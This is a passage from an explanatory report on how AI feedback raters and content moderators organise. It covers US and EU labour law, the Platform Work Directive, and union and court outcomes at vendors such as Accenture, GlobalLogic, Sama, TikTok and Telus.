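The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act would address several of these problems by treating more contractors as employees, widening the definition of a joint employer and fining companies that break labour law. The House of Representatives passed it in 2021, but the Senate never did. Unions and their allies still want it, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) shows. For now the NLRB is moving in the opposite direction. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported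 that its new Republican majority was ready to overturn precedents from the Biden years.

### Freelancers and platforms in the European Union

EU competition law also treats freelancers as businesses. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch union's agreement setting minimum fees for freelance substitute orchestra players. It held that such an agreement is exempt from competition law only if the freelancers are in fact in the same position as employees.

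The European Commission took a more generous view in its 2022 guidelines on collective agreements by "solo self-employed" people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. It considers that competition law does not apply to their agreements on working conditions, including pay, in three situations:

- They earn at least half of their annual work income from one customer.
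- They work side by side with employees who do the same job for the same customer.
- They work through a digital labour platform.

The Commission also promised not to act against agreements with a stronger customer, such as one with annual turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff. A freelance rater in Lisbon who finds work through a vendor's platform would normally be in the third group, even if the platform provided only a tenth of her income. If her collective dealt directly with a large developer, the Commission's promise would cover the agreement because of the developer's size.

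The guidelines make a collective safer, but they don't oblige anyone to negotiate with it, and they don't bind national courts. They also don't cover people who only earn money from an asset, so a collective licence for existing recordings or rubrics may be less protected than an agreement on next month's hourly rate. The EU's *Charter of Fundamental Rights* includes a right to collective bargaining, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* explains that the Charter binds EU institutions and governments, so a company's decision does not automatically breach it.

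The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires each country to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A rater who won employee status this way would have the same right to join a union and bargain as any other employee in that country.

The directive covers online data work because its definition of a platform includes services that organise paid work through a website or app, whether people do it online or in a particular place. The platform must also use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A vendor that interviews applicants with AI and installs tracking software seems likely to meet this requirement, but one whose managers assign work to ordinary employees might not qualify as a platform. The work must take place in the EU, so the directive doesn't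 protect a rater in Nairobi even if the vendor is in Berlin.

Some of its rules also help people who remain self-employed. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and must not read the messages. Platforms also may not process personal data to predict who will join a union.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many did so in time. Delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until it becomes national law, though the Commission can take a late government to court. Older national laws may not fill the gap. Spain's 2021 presumption of employment, for example, covers delivery riders but not raters.

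### What organised data workers have won

Content moderators, who remove violent or illegal material from social media, have organised more often than people who rate AI answers. The two jobs differ, but the same outsourcing companies often employ both groups, and moderators' decisions can also train software.

| Workers | Main result so far | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Help writers at Accenture, United States | Two-year contract with the vendor | Signed agreement |
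| YouTube Music team at Cognizant, United States | Order for Google to bargain, later void | Ruling without an agreement |
| Google's AI raters at GlobalLogic, United States | News coverage and complaints about dismissals | Publicity |
| Facebook moderators in Kenya | Permission to sue Meta in Kenyan courts | Court ruling |
| Data Labelers Association, Kenya | A membership organisation | Publicity, with no known recognition by a vendor |
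| TikTok, Majorel and Telus staff in Germany | Works councils | Legal recognition |
| Telus moderators in Barcelona | Redundancy terms | Signed agreement |

The Google Help writers signed the agreement most relevant to feedback, although it covers only about 25 people. They approved it in December 2024, a month after the NLRB's first ruling on joint employment. Google did not sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024) reports that the agreement guarantees permanent remote work, bans Accenture from tracking keystrokes and mouse movements, and creates a committee where managers must consider workers' views on software tools. It also provides six weeks' severance pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Help Content Creation Team*. Talks on a second contract were under way in April 2026, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet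 Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, and the first was due to expire around the end of the year.

The vendor GlobalLogic employed people to rate and rewrite answers for Google's AI products, which is almost exactly the work of a feedback collective. Many had advanced degrees. Wired reported in September 2025 that raters hired directly earned $28–32 an hour, while those who did the same work through other contractors earned $18–22. Some raters joined the Alphabet Workers Union and demanded fairer pay and more secure jobs. GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in at least two rounds in August 2025, and two workers complained to the NLRB that it had fired them unfairly.

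The outcome of the complaints is unclear. The company said the project was winding down, and many workers who had not organised also lost their jobs, so the layoffs alone don't prove retaliation. But they reduced the number of workers a union could represent.

Thousands of Google contractors received a raise in February 2023, without any agreement, after the union protested over low pay and benefits, Alba (2023) reported in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*. The timing suggests that pressure helped, but workers without an agreement have no way to enforce the next raise.

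### Kenya's courts and associations

Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, dismissed the moderator Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he tried to organise colleagues who reviewed Facebook posts. He sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. When Sama gave up content moderation the next year, 184 of its moderators also went to court. They argued that they had lost their jobs for organising, and that Meta's new vendor, Majorel, had refused to hire them.

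In June 2023 a Kenyan judge provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' real employer. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial in Kenya. These decisions settled where the moderators could bring their claims, but did not award them money or a contract. They went further than the American rulings in that the case continued after the vendor's contract ended.

On 1 May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI through vendors voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Some had labelled violent and sexual text to make ChatGPT safer. Five members of the union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work as precarious. The union has given moderators a public voice, but it has no known agreement with any company.

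The Data Labelers Association represents workers closer to AI training. Joan Kinyua, a data worker, founded it with colleagues, and SUPERRR's *Data Work* describes the policy meeting where they announced its launch. Computer Weekly reported early in 2025 that 339 people had joined in the first week. Workers can join an association like this without an employer's consent, which helps those who work for several platforms, but the platforms can ignore the association.

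### Works councils and strikes in Europe

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, and the employer has to deal with it. The council has a say over software that monitors employees, among other things, and can negotiate compensation when a company makes large job cuts. It cannot call a strike and does not represent freelancers. Staff at TikTok, Majorel and Telus have set up councils.

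Even with both a works council and a union, TikTok employees in Berlin bargained mainly over the terms on which they would leave. In 2025 the company planned to cut about 150 jobs there, mostly in moderation, and to rely more on AI and outside contractors. The union, ver.di, called a strike and demanded severance of three years' pay and a one-year extension of the notice period. Strikers complained on placards that they had trained the machines that would replace them. TikTok would talk to the works council but not to the union.

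Spanish content moderators have also held strikes, which organisers elsewhere cite as an inspiration, but it is unclear what the strikes achieved. The best-documented outcome in Spain came when Telus cut about 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended a moderation contract. The union CCOO negotiated compensation for the redundancies but could not get the contract restored.

### Secrecy, isolation and disappearing work

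Confidentiality clauses can make organising risky. In 2023 Telus suspended Cengiz Haksöz, a moderator in Essen who was helping to set up a works council, after he spoke about the job to a committee of the German parliament. The National Labor Relations Act gives American employees the right to discuss pay and conditions with one another whatever their contracts say, but it does not protect freelancers. In their 2025 survey report, the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity called on companies to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking confidentiality clauses.

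Isolation is easier to overcome when people share an employer. The Google Help writers all worked remotely, but they belonged to one team with continuing work, and 26 of them voted for a union. GlobalLogic's raters found one another partly through the company's chat channels, until managers restricted use of the channels. A freelancer who knows the project only by a codename may have no such channel, so the European directive's rule on private communication could matter more to organisers than the presumption of employment.

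Short projects end before even workers who organise quickly can win a contract. The Google Help writers needed about five months from their first efforts to official certification as a union, and another thirteen to sign a contract. Twelve six-week feedback projects could have run one after another in that time. An association that people keep between projects, as in Kenya, suits short projects better, but it has to find a way to bargain without a fixed workplace.

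Organisers can lose their jobs, as Motaung did, but workers can also lose theirs when a customer ends its contract with their employer. Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen in March 2024, a year after some of Appen's American raters campaigned for better pay. The union said about 2,000 people were affected. There is no proof that Google acted because of the campaign. The cases at Cognizant, Appen and Telus in Barcelona show that a union whose only contract is with the vendor has little protection if the vendor loses its customer.

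Developers and platforms can also move the work abroad. After the lawsuits in Nairobi, Meta used moderators in Ghana. In 2025 the Guardian reported complaints there about pay and mental health, and the moderators then prepared their own legal claims. Moving the work may therefore only delay a dispute, but the original workers still lose their bargaining power.

### Data Workers United

Data Workers United, a network launched in late November 2026, is trying to connect these groups. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people joined its first online meeting. Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States are behind the network, along with two organisations that have long supported them, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin non-profit Superrr.

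Over the next two years the network plans to offer training, contact with other workers and help in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. At the first meeting, one participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A worker from Venezuela advised people to start by talking to others and collecting information.

The money comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Donations let workers, many of whom earn little, take part without paying dues. One group also credited outside help, telling Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers investigate their own conditions, that a Kenyan lawyer and supporters in Germany had helped it prepare to launch. But members have no vote on whether a donor keeps giving, and many earlier data cooperatives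 also depended on grants.

Data Workers United is a network without a union's mandate to sign contracts. Its most useful contribution might be helping workers share information. If raters in Kenya and Germany learn that they work for the same client, they can at least stop the client from telling each group that the other is cheaper.

### Whether any agreement covers the feedback itself

No public agreement seems to control how a developer uses its raters' judgements. The Accenture contract comes closest to regulating how feedback is collected, because it bans keystroke tracking and gives workers a say in tools. A similar ban for raters would protect their privacy but remove one of the few ways to detect raters who paste in a chatbot's answers.

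American labour law makes it hard for unions to win limits on how developers use workers' ratings. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they may refuse to discuss other subjects. Since *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a union has not been allowed to refuse an agreement because it lacks terms on those other subjects. Training, unfair rejections and the time allowed for each comparison would probably count as working conditions, but whether the developer may use the ratings in a chatbot that screens job applicants probably would not.

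A cooperative of freelancers, by contrast, can put a ban on hiring uses into its contract with the developer, because nothing limits the subjects that two businesses may discuss. But its members lack a union's secure protection if they jointly refuse to work until the developer accepts.

Even employees take a risk when they refuse work because of its purpose. In 1980, American dockers refused to handle cargo for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that judges could not simply order them back to work, but in another case that year it held the boycott illegal because it hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. A vendor might make the same complaint about raters who refused work because they objected to its client's customers.

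Actors have shown that a union can bargain over later use of its members' work when that work is hard to replace. In July 2025, after a strike of almost a year, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract with video game companies. Under the contract, companies need a performer's consent to create a digital replica, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Raters could ask for a similar clause that, during a dispute, stops a developer from training new models on their earlier judgements. They would need an auditor to find out whether the developer had complied, because their judgements would not be recognisable in a model the way an actor's voice is in a game.
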